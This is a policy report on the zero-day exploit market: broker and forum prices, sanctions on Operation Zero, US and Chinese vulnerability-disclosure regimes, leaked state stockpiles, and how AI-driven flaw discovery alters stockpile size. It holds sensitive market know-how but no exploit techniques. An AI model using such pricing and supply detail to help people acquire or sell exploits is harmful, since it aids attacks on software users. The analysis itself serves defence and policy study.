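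A buyer may pay more for exclusive rights to an exploit, because each use risks exposing it. Emails leaked from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015 provide some evidence of this. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a list that AI agents compiled from leaks, court files and press reports, takes its Hacking Team figures from the researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich's analysis of the emails. The company bought three non-exclusive exploits for the Flash browser plug-in for $39,000 to $45,000 each. It paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit, for which the seller had asked $100,000. The products differ, so exclusivity may explain only part of the gap. The list gives the wrong date for Williams's sentence, so figures that rest on it alone need some caution.

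A promise of exclusivity is hard to enforce. The US government and its allies were supposed to be the only customers for Trenchant's tools, but they had no way of knowing that the company's general manager was selling copies.

Some brokers never own the exploit and take a commission for arranging the sale. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq told *Forbes* that he had arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000. His usual commission was 15 percent, or $37,500 on that sale. Other brokers, such as Operation Zero, buy exploits outright and earn the difference between the purchase and resale prices. That difference may be much larger than a commission if the broker can sell the same exploit to several customers.

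### What brokers offer for an AI developer's software

In early 2026, TrendAI collected the public price lists of several buyers. The table below gives figures for products that an AI developer is likely to use. The prizes are from Pwn2Own, a Zero Day Initiative contest in which researchers attack fully updated products. A hypervisor is software that runs several separate virtual machines on one computer. A zero-click exploit works without any action by the victim.

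| Product | What the exploit does | Crowdfense's offer | Zerodium's last known offer | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN and firewall appliances from Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall | Runs code remotely | $100,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Linux | Gives an ordinary account administrator rights | $100,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Exchange mail servers and SharePoint collaboration servers | Runs code remotely | $250,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
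| VMware ESXi hypervisor | Escapes from a virtual machine | $500,000 | Not listed | $150,000 to $250,000 |
| Apache web server | Runs code remotely | $500,000 | $200,000 to $500,000 | Not listed |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | Full chain | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $85,000 to $200,000 |
| Android phones | Zero-click full chain | $5 million | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| iPhones | Zero-click full chain | $5 million to $7 million | $2 million | $250,000 |

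The Zerodium column shows historical prices, which TrendAI includes only for reference. Zerodium was the first broker to publish a full price chart. Phone exploit chains appear to have become more expensive since then, but the prices may differ because the brokers have different customers.

Operation Zero has advertised the largest sums. In September 2023 it said it was raising its payouts for some phone exploits from $200,000 to as much as $20 million. It added that "the end user is a non-NATO country", as CyberScoop reported from Williams's plea hearing. In March 2025 the company offered up to $4 million for a full chain of exploits against the messaging service Telegram, according to SecurityWeek.

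The price lists leave out much of what matters to an AI developer. TrendAI's tables contain no price for the software that trains and runs models or for identity servers, which decide who may log in. Crowdfense wants exploits for equipment from Ivanti and F5 but publishes no price for them. Attackers have repeatedly targeted Ivanti's VPN product since 2021.

### What sellers ask on criminal forums

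BI.ZONE examined forum listings for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the listings, the website software WordPress for 15 percent, Linux for 7 percent, and Fortinet for 7 or 8 percent, depending on the news report. The Fortinet listings covered its VPN software, its firewalls and the system that manages them. About 44 percent of listings concerned systems attackers could reach from the internet. One seller offered a tool that would take over a Google account after its owner clicked a link. Such a tool would be a serious threat to any company whose staff use Google accounts to log in to other systems.

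Nobody has verified most of these claims. Only a quarter of the sellers said their exploit worked on current versions of the software. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77 percent of the flaws never received a public description. Those flaws may still be secret, or some may never have existed.

The asking prices give further reason for doubt. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026), a notice from a Russian security company under US sanctions, describes a complete iPhone chain offered for $17,000, with non-exclusive copies at $900 to $3,000. Crowdfense offers at least $2.5 million for a one-click chain against Safari, the iPhone's browser, so anyone selling a working exploit at that price would give up more than 99 percent of its value. Fraud or exaggeration seems the most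 likely explanation, although a criminal whom brokers refuse to deal with might have to accept very little.

Other listings are more plausible. A seller asked $80,000 for an exploit against the website software Joomla, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). In February 2026 someone offered a zero-day in Kerio Connect, a mail server, and the security company ZeroFox considered that seller credible. Even for a plausible listing, an asking price does not show that anyone paid it.

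### Why offers differ from real payments

A broker's published price is usually the most it will pay, and it applies only to a complete, reliable exploit chain that works against the latest version of the product. Most exploits fall short of this, so the broker can offer less. If the contract spreads payment over several months, a patch can reduce the amount further. Publishing a very high price is also cheap advertising, since newspapers report it and the broker may never have to pay it.

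Operation Zero has at least once agreed to a price in line with its public list. Court papers describe its $2 million contract with Williams as consistent with an offer it had advertised three months earlier. *Confirmed Historical Prices* divides the broker's $20 million offer by the $162,500 that Williams received per tool and concludes that the offer was more than 120 times the real price. That comparison is misleading because the $20 million was the top offer for a phone exploit, whereas Williams sold what prosecutors call exploit "components", and the court records do not identify the products they attacked. The $162,500 also reflects only the money he had received so far, not what the broker had agreed to pay.

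Williams was also in a weak position to bargain, because he was selling stolen goods under a false name and could hardly approach Trenchant's usual customers. His lawyer told the court that he had chosen the products least likely to cause harm. If so, his prices may be well below what a legitimate supplier would charge for its best work.

Offers can also understate what the final customer pays, because they are the broker's purchase prices and exclude its profit, the work of turning an exploit into a usable tool, and later support. Suppliers with long-standing government contracts have no reason to publish their prices. The maker of an exploit may be paid several times if more than one agency buys it, which could be why Williams put such a high value on two of Trenchant's tools.

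Confirmed government payments show how much the price of an exploit depends on what the buyer gets. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into the locked iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, *The Washington Post* reported in 2021. The seller was Azimuth Security, one of two firms that later became Trenchant. The price was high for the time, although the FBI already had the phone and did not need to attack it remotely.

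Spyware companies charge customers for a set number of targets. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* also includes a 2016 NSO price list that *The New York Times* obtained. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone in all. The prices are old, but they show why a customer with few targets might rent access and let the spyware company pay for the exploits. The purchase price of an exploit is a poor measure of a state's cost per attack, because the state can use the exploit many times.

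Offers for a single exploit can vary widely. In a 2007 paper, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit to a US government agency. The agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and Miller eventually accepted $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. With few buyers and no public record of sales, a researcher could easily have accepted the lowest offer.

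### Are exploits for edge devices cheap?

TrendAI argues that exploits for edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, sell for far less than their usefulness to spies would justify. Part of its evidence is a price list published by the Nvwa Project, a Chinese buyer that openly sought flaws and was active in 2020. TrendAI reports that the list priced flaws in edge devices well below those in phones and computers. It reproduces an archived screenshot of the list but uses other buyers' prices in its calculations, so the list is better evidence that edge-device flaws are priced lower than it is of how much lower.

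Crowdfense likewise offers 50 to 70 times as much for an iPhone chain as for an exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet appliance, and 15 times as much for a desktop Chrome chain. The gap is smaller for Firefox, where a full chain brings only $300,000.

These comparisons are between complete chains and single exploits. A phone chain usually needs several exploits, while one flaw can be enough to run an attacker's code on a firewall. The firewall price looks less unusual when compared with other individual exploits, because Crowdfense also offers $100,000 for one that gives administrator rights on Windows or Linux. But an attacker who wants a first foothold in a company cares about the total price of getting in, which is low for edge devices.

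It is less clear that they are underpriced. TrendAI compares what Crowdfense offers with what researchers win at Pwn2Own. It finds that the broker pays 20 to 40 times the prize for phone exploits, but only 2 to 5 times for home router exploits. TrendAI's own figures give a wider range for routers, from 2 to almost 17 times, because the broker offers $50,000 and the prizes range from $3,000 to $25,000. The comparison also covers only home equipment, because the contest has no prize for the firewalls that companies use.

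A low price may simply mean that flaws in these devices are easy to find. Buyers will not pay millions for an exploit that several researchers can supply within weeks, however useful it is. TrendAI also has a commercial interest in the subject because it is part of a company that sells security products. Neither point is reassuring for an AI developer, whose VPN gateway is exposed to the internet whatever the reason for the price.

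Public offers can also be slow to reflect changes in the cost of finding flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (October 2026) put a value of $250,000 on a Chrome chain that the security company XBOW had built in six days with AI, a sixth of Crowdfense's offer for a desktop Chrome chain.

### Sanctions, export controls and the Pall Mall Process

On 24 February 2026, the day of Williams's sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The Treasury's announcement, which the forum user digicat reposted in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, says that Operation Zero has sought business from foreign intelligence agencies since 2021 and has tried to develop ways to extract the sensitive data that people upload to AI applications. The sanctions also covered Advance Security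 Solutions, a second exploit broker, which operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

The sanctions freeze any property these parties have within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. They also cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. The State Department used a second law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, for the first time. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects the government to use this act more widely, according to its summary, *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*. But the act applies to the theft of trade secrets, so it would not cover a researcher who found a flaw independently and sold it to the same broker. Williams's criminal charges were also for theft.

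Neither measure bans the trade in exploits. A Russian researcher can still sell to Operation Zero, and the Russian government can still buy from it. Foreign banks and companies that deal with the firm risk penalties, which may make it harder for the firm to pay people abroad. But it paid Williams in cryptocurrency, and he converted the money through a service that generally did not collect customers' identities. A broker can also set up a company under a new name. Zelenyuk already controlled another company, in the United Arab Emirates, and the United States sanctioned it too.

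There is little evidence so far that the sanctions have reduced supply. Google's counts of exploited zero-days end in 2025, before the sanctions began, and Charrier and colleagues describe the yearly totals up to then as stabilising between 60 and 100. BI.ZONE found sellers active on forums through October 2026, but it published no comparison with earlier months, and the sanctions targeted a different part of the market. The prosecution had a clearer effect because it stopped a supplier who had delivered eight tools in just over three years. It may also deter other insiders. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from his job during that period, compared with the $1.3 million that prosecutors say he made from the thefts.

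Export controls apply to a wider range of sellers. The main international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. Since 2013 its control list has included systems for creating, delivering and commanding "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In 2017 the members added exemptions for people who report flaws or respond to attacks, after researchers complained that the rules could make ordinary security work illegal.

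The arrangement is not legally binding, so each member writes and enforces its own licensing rules. US rules that took effect in 2022 generally require a licence to sell the listed items to government customers in countries such as Russia and China. Russia is a member and can license its own brokers as it likes. China and the United Arab Emirates, where Crowdfense operates, are not members. The rules are also hard to enforce because a seller can send an exploit as a file in an encrypted message.

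Export controls have had some effect on companies that trade openly. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales outside Europe. It was later sold for one euro, though the loss of the licence was probably not the main cause, since a leak in 2015 had already exposed its exploits and customers. The rules also discouraged some defensive work. Hewlett-Packard, which then ran the Zero Day Initiative, pulled out of a Pwn2Own contest in Japan in 2015 because the rules were difficult to comply with.

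In February 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, in which governments, companies and researchers work to limit the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed its code of practice for governments. They agreed to oversee their own use of such tools, to consider a supplier's conduct when buying, and to use measures such as export controls against irresponsible sellers. The code is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. No published data show that it has reduced the number of exploits for sale. It could change what suppliers do if the participating governments, some of which are large customers, refused to buy from companies that also sell to their adversaries.

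## How states build, keep and lose stockpiles

States are the main customers for exploits, but they can also employ people to find flaws, receive flaws from allies, require companies to report them, or copy an exploit that another state has used. How a state obtains flaws affects how many it holds and whether anyone in its government considers telling the vendor about them.

### Where a state's zero-days come from

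In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found that American agencies still build sophisticated tools themselves but increasingly buy from private firms. Her study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with about thirty people, many of them anonymous, who build, sell, buy or study such tools. Large defence contractors win the contracts and pass much of the difficult work to small research firms. A contract may pay for a single exploit, a year's access to everything a firm finds, or researchers to assist a government team. Some agencies have bought a firm's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted.

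Middlemen add a lot to the price. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a good bug for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, spent $25 million on zero-days in 2013, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by the privacy group EPIC.

States can also get exploits from allies or steal them. The United States shares intelligence closely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and DeSombre Bernsen thinks they probably share hacking tools too. North Korean hackers have repeatedly targeted researchers to steal their exploits. An agency that detects an attack on its own country's networks may also be able to recover the exploit and reuse it.

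Nobody outside government knows how large these stockpiles are. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, used interviews, public documents and budget figures to estimate that the NSA held only dozens of zero-days. Fortune (2016) reported that most of the hackers in his audience had guessed hundreds.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. $25 million a year would buy 100 exploits at $250,000 each, the price of the iPhone exploit that the Grugq brokered in 2012. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it reviewed in products made or used in the United States. If it kept nine of each year's 100 exploits for an average of 6.9 years, its stockpile would level off at about 62. If it disclosed none, the stockpile would level off at about 690, so its size depends heavily on disclosure policy. The calculation leaves out flaws that the NSA found itself,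 and many exploits cost less than $250,000, so 62 could easily be too low. Healey's estimate also drew on budget figures, so its agreement with this one is weak evidence.

### How the United States decides what to disclose

Until 2010 American agencies had no common procedure for sharing knowledge of flaws or deciding what to do with them, according to Healey's history, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A classified policy introduced one that year. A copy released in 2015, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*, shows that the policy covered flaws found by the government or its contractors and those reported by companies or foreign allies.

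The current rules are in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The procedure has five steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, sends a description to a secretariat run by the NSA. It lists the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret.
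2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and to say whether they agree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree, their specialists try to settle the matter. The Equities Review Board then decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Ten bodies sit on it: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office.
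4. An agency that objects to the result can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it every year.

The board considers four kinds of interest: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. On defence, it considers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. On intelligence, it considers what the flaw can reveal about important targets and whether the agency has another way to get that information. The charter gives these factors no fixed weights. It also allows compromises, such as restricting how agencies use a flaw, or telling certain organisations how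 to protect themselves but not what the flaw is.

Several kinds of flaw do not go to the vote. The process does not cover flaws that agencies found before it began in February 2010. An agency reports a flaw to the board's chair under separate, classified rules if an agreement with a foreign or private partner restricts disclosure or if a sensitive operation depends on the flaw. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees also described waivers for agencies that need to use a flaw immediately.

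How an agency buys an exploit can also affect whether the flaw is reviewed for disclosure. In 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the flaw used to open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone to the equities process, because it had bought the use of a tool but not the technical details. DeSombre Bernsen says that exploits sold individually go through that process, while complete spyware services fall under a 2023 executive order on commercial spyware. The order deals with security risks to the government and misuse by foreign governments, so an agency can comply without considering whether to tell the affected software's vendor about the flaw.

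The government publishes very little about the results. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, pointed out that the 91 percent figure does not show when the NSA disclosed the flaws. A flaw that the NSA exploited for five years and then reported would count as disclosed. A former White House official said it was reasonable to assume that the NSA had already used many of the disclosed flaws to gather intelligence, according to a 2015 report carried by Lincoln Daily News. A later government report gave a total of 39 disclosures for 2023, including ten flaws that the board had reviewed in earlier years, but no figure for the flaws still secret.

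### Arguments for keeping flaws and for disclosing them

Agencies keep flaws secret because they need them to spy on well-defended targets. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that an exploit for a widely used product now takes six to eighteen months to develop, compared with about two months in Ablon and Bogart's older cost estimate. An agency that discloses a flaw therefore loses an exploit that is slow and expensive to replace, perhaps in the middle of an operation. If few other people would have found the flaw, the public gains little from the disclosure.

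The case for disclosure is that the flaw is in everyone's copy of the software. While the agency uses it against a few targets, hospitals, banks and AI companies remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. A patch protects all of them and also makes the exploit useless to any hostile state that has it.

The disagreement is about how likely a hostile party is to obtain a secret flaw and how much harm would result. Suppose a flaw produces intelligence worth $10 million a year. If a hostile party has a 6 percent chance of obtaining it that year, keeping it secret makes sense as long as the resulting harm would be below about $167 million. At 20 percent, the limit falls to $50 million. Both rates are within the range of rediscovery estimates from Ablon and Bogart and from Herr and colleagues, so the evidence on rediscovery cannot settle on its own whether to keep a flaw. The possible harm is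 even harder to estimate, because most flaws cause no disaster and a few cause enormous damage.

Besides the risk of rediscovery, a government that buys an exploit faces the risk that the broker may have sold it to another government too. The broker can explain any overlap by claiming that someone else found the flaw independently. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that a capability is theirs alone. That uncertainty weakens the argument for secrecy most for the government's most expensive exploits.

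Defenders of secrecy reply that disclosure can also harm the public. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw, then exploit it against organisations that are slow to update. A patch may also help a foreign intelligence service recognise past operations. These are reasons to plan a disclosure carefully, but they apply whenever a flaw becomes public, and most flaws eventually do. The stronger argument for secrecy is that some intelligence can be collected only by exploiting undisclosed flaws, though outsiders cannot check how often that is true.

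### Proposals to change the process

In 2016 two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, wanted the president to formalise the process in an executive order and to publish its rules and an annual report (The Intercept, *Ex White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools*, 2016). They also wanted the government to stop signing nondisclosure agreements when it buys exploits, and questioned whether the NSA could be neutral when it both protects systems and spies on them. The government published the rules in 2017, and Congress later required annual reporting. But the charter kept the exception for partner agreements and left the NSA running the secretariat.

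In *After the Flood*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the government retains flaws for offensive operations. They call for moving beyond the process, which Daniel used to oversee as White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were too dangerous to keep from vendors.

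The process looks badly suited to a surge in discovered flaws, because ten bodies can debate a few dozen a year but could not give thousands the same attention. The government could disclose most kinds of flaw automatically and reserve the board's time for exceptions. Alternatively, it could let agencies decide routine cases themselves, but that would remove the board's outside check. The government also gains less by keeping a flaw secret if other people's AI models can find it.

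A perspective article featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort, in which governments work with software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations.

### China's reporting rules

China requires companies to report flaws to the state under its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021. The regulations apply to companies that provide hardware or software in China, network operators, and people who look for flaws or publish them.

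A company that learns of a flaw in its product must assess it and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could cause and how far that harm could extend. The ministry passes the information to a police-run notification centre and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that coordinates responses to computer security incidents. The company must also fix the flaw and tell its users, but the two-day reporting deadline applies whether or not a patch exists.

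The rules for independent researchers are looser. The state encourages them to report to the ministry but does not generally require it. They must not publish details before the vendor has a fix, unless they have consulted the vendor and the authorities, and they must not release tools made for exploiting the flaw. They also must not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore report a Chrome flaw to Google, but cannot legally sell it to a foreign broker.

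The Chinese rules give the state a head start. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a vendor subject to the Chinese rules took all 90 days, the ministry could know about the flaw for 88 days before customers did. DeSombre Bernsen notes that under the rules, even technology companies with no offensive team or government contract supply the state with flaws.

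There is good evidence that intelligence agencies can see the reports. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that CNCERT/CC shares reports with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Other partners had past links to military hacking. The study shows that these partners had access to the reports, but not that hackers used any particular one.

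Microsoft said in 2022 that an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. The timing fits, but better detection or more spending on exploits could also explain the increase. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that a researcher demonstrated an iPhone exploit at a Chinese hacking contest in November 2018, and that hackers used it against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw two months later. This is more direct evidence that such transfers happen, but the exploit came from a contest held before the rules existed, so the case doesn't show how many transfers result from compulsory reports.

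The authorities take the rules seriously. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the software's American maintainers. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving advance samples of exploit code to security companies in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China.

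The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, has a much narrower reporting requirement than China's. It requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours, under a duty set to begin in September 2026, but the only flaws it covers are those that attackers are already exploiting. A European agency with access to the reports would learn of far fewer unused flaws than its Chinese counterpart.

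### How the American and Chinese systems compare

DeSombre Bernsen compares how the two countries find researchers and buy their work. The table combines her findings with the reporting rules.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Defence contractors, which rely on small research firms | Large technology and security companies, along with smaller firms |
| What private firms sell | Mostly tools that agencies then use | Tools, hacking operations and stolen data |
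| What buyers prefer | Reliable, stealthy zero-days, often for the buyer's exclusive use | Shorter contracts, with continued use of exploits after the flaws become public |
| Duty to report unpatched flaws to the state | No general duty for companies | Companies must report within two days |
| Role of large technology companies | They fix flaws and often obstruct their own government's hackers | Several supply research or services to the government |

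The American system requires very high quality, which makes it slow and expensive. Buyers may pay for extra testing. Security clearance requirements keep many small and foreign firms from bidding directly, but these firms often do the work anyway through middlemen, who charge a fee. Agencies rarely buy an exploit together because moving money between them takes too long.

China spreads the work among more firms and lets them do more of it. Leaked documents from iSoon, a hacking contractor in Chengdu, show that it sold stolen data and break-ins as well as software. One of its founders complained that iSoon had a team of 100 while large rivals had 10,000 people.

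DeSombre Bernsen says that China's supply of trained hackers is far larger than America's. Only 21 of the 461 university centres that the NSA recognises for cybersecurity are certified to teach cyber operations, and new graduates usually need at least another year of training to produce an exploit they can sell. Only four of the 17 teams at the 2024 Pwn2Own contest in Ireland were American. American firms make up for some of the shortage by hiring abroad.

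These figures describe the number of people available, which is a poor guide to how many zero-days each country holds. An agency with a few exceptional researchers could have a better stockpile than one with thousands of average ones. Many of DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees sell exploits or used to buy them, and would benefit from the larger budgets she recommends. She discloses that one interviewee is her husband, who runs a Pentagon programme to automate work on exploit chains. Officials and vendors both complained that the United States buys inefficiently, so that finding seems solid, but the study cannot show which country has more ways into an AI company.

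### How stockpiles leak

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited the file-sharing system in Windows and let an attacker run code on another machine without a password. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the group published the exploit in April.

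Other attackers adopted EternalBlue within weeks. In May the WannaCry ransomware, which the United States attributes to North Korea, used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, followed in June and spread to companies around the world. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion. Besides using EternalBlue, NotPetya stole passwords from the computers it infected, so it could reach patched machines on the same network.

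EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when these attacks happened, and organisations that had installed the patch everywhere were much safer. Defenders of the equities process can fairly blame slow updating for much of the damage. But the NSA had kept quiet about the flaw for years, which left the world two months to fix it. Public demands for openness grew after the leak, and the White House responded with the 2017 charter, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

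The CIA lost its tools to an insider, a programmer named Joshua Schulte, who copied documents about the agency's hacking methods in 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017. An internal CIA review found that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Staff in his unit shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on portable drives. The review concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if WikiLeaks had not published the material. Peter Williams later used a portable drive in much the same way to take exploits from Trenchant.

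An adversary can also learn an exploit by being attacked with it. EpMe was an NSA exploit from around 2013 that gave an ordinary Windows account administrator rights. The Israeli security company Check Point reported in 2021 that APT31, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had copied it by 2014 and was using its version by 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 after the defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported an attack, and the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's original the following month. Check Point thought APT31 had probably captured the exploit during an American operation against a Chinese target, on another victim's network that both sides were watching, or from the NSA's attack servers.

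Studies of rediscovery count people who find a flaw independently, so they miss cases like EpMe, an exploit that the NSA built and APT31 copied. APT31 probably got its copy because the NSA had used the exploit. Using a flaw can therefore raise the chance that an adversary gets it, which matters to the argument about keeping flaws.

The equities process handles the risk of theft poorly because the board reviews flaws one at a time, while a thief can take the whole stockpile. If an agency had a 5 percent chance of losing its entire stockpile in any year, each flaw's annual risk of exposure would nearly double from the 5.76 percent that Ablon and Bogart estimate for rediscovery alone. Nobody can estimate the true probability of theft from two American leaks, but it is too high to ignore.

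### What governments tell AI developers

An AI developer's own government may therefore know how to break into the developer's network and choose not to tell it. Chinese AI companies run Linux and much of the same machine-learning software as their American competitors, so an American agency that wanted to spy on them would have a reason to keep secret any flaws that also expose American model weights. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but nothing in the published charter would prevent it.

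No agency on the Equities Review Board has protecting AI companies as its main job. Homeland Security or Commerce could argue for them, but only if its representatives know what software the companies use and how much harm a theft of weights would do. A developer could give those departments that information in advance. Under its charter, the board could then send AI companies protective advice while keeping a software flaw secret. Such advice is the most direct form of early warning in the existing rules, though the board has no duty to give it and it might reveal where the flaw is.

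Other measures are voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security, and said that agencies should tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities "as appropriate". That wording lets agencies keep secret any flaws they want to use. It also refers to AI vulnerabilities, whereas the flaw that exposes a developer's weights may be in an ordinary firewall.

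President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws, check them and coordinate patches. The NSA advises on it. The order does not mention the equities process or require agencies to contribute flaws they are already keeping secret. A developer that takes part may hear sooner about flaws that other participants find, but it has no right to hear about flaws the NSA knows about.

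The same order gives the government a possible new source of zero-days. Developers can volunteer to give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. Confidentiality and use restrictions apply, but the order has no specific rule about flaws that officials find with the models. CPO Magazine reports that the NSA has already used Mythos, an Anthropic model, to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. That work is defensive, but the same search could turn up flaws in commercial software that an agency might want to keep.

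The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, started work under the Treasury in July 2026, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its reports go into a system run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes several specialists who doubt that it can handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the centre lacked the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Most researchers will also keep reporting to vendors first, so the clearinghouse will receive reports of only a small share of new flaws.

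A large collection of unpatched flaws would also be worth stealing. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". She notes that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that helps run the clearinghouse, left keys to its cloud services in a public code repository for six months. An intruder in the reporting system would gain what RAND calls direct access to zero-days at scale. How much an earlier warning helps AI developers therefore depends on how quickly the clearinghouse gets flaws fixed and how well it protects the reports until then.

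## How AI discovery changes supply, price and lifetime

AI models can now find software flaws in hours instead of the weeks a researcher used to need. Attackers can use them to collect more zero-days, but vendors and rival attackers can run the same models on the same software, so each flaw is likely to stay secret for less time. A stockpile therefore grows only if its owner adds new flaws faster than old ones are lost. There is far more data on how many flaws AI finds than on how long the remaining ones stay hidden.

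### Two opposed effects on a stockpile

By the stockpile formula, an agency that acquires 10 zero-days a year and keeps each for 6.9 years holds 69. If AI triples its acquisitions to 30 a year but cuts the mean lifetime to six months, the stockpile falls to 15. Other combinations would leave it unchanged or make it grow. Apart from the 6.9 years, these numbers are illustrative.

| Zero-days acquired per year | Mean private lifetime | Steady stockpile |
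|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 years | 69 |
| 30 | 6 months | 15 |
| 30 | 2.3 years | 69 |
| 30 | 4 years | 120 |
| 138 | 6 months | 69 |
| 300 | 6 months | 150 |
| 300 | 1 month | 25 |

An agency that acquires 30 flaws a year gains from AI as long as those flaws last more than 2.3 years on average. If they last only six months, it must acquire more than 138 a year to gain.

A real stockpile would mix flaws that AI tools find easily with flaws that they miss. For example, an agency might acquire 40 easy flaws a year that last three months each, and 10 hard ones that last five years each. It would eventually hold 10 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, so the hard ones would make up five sixths of its stock despite being only a fifth of its acquisitions.

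These are long-run figures. How quickly an agency would lose its existing 69 zero-days depends on whether AI tools can find them. If they can, and the old flaws also last only six months on average, the agency's stock falls to about 35 after six months and 22 after a year. If AI tools miss the old flaws, the agency still has about 60 of them after a year, plus 13 new ones, for a total slightly above the original 69.

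Shorter lifetimes hurt exploit chains most, because a patch for any one flaw breaks the whole chain. A chain of three flaws has about a 90 percent chance of still working after three months if the mean lifetime of a flaw is 6.9 years, but a 22 percent chance if it is six months. Both figures assume that flaws are disclosed at a constant rate and fixed independently of one another.

Exploit lifetimes probably won't fall equally for all software. Browser makers constantly run AI tools over their own code, but few people will do the same for the firmware of a specialised AI chip or a training tool with few users. An attacker can now search such a product cheaply, while its flaws may last almost as long as before, so stockpiles of exploits for niche products could well grow. AI developers can scan the niche tools they wrote themselves, but they usually don't have the source code for their VPN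 gateways.

### What AI tools have found for defenders

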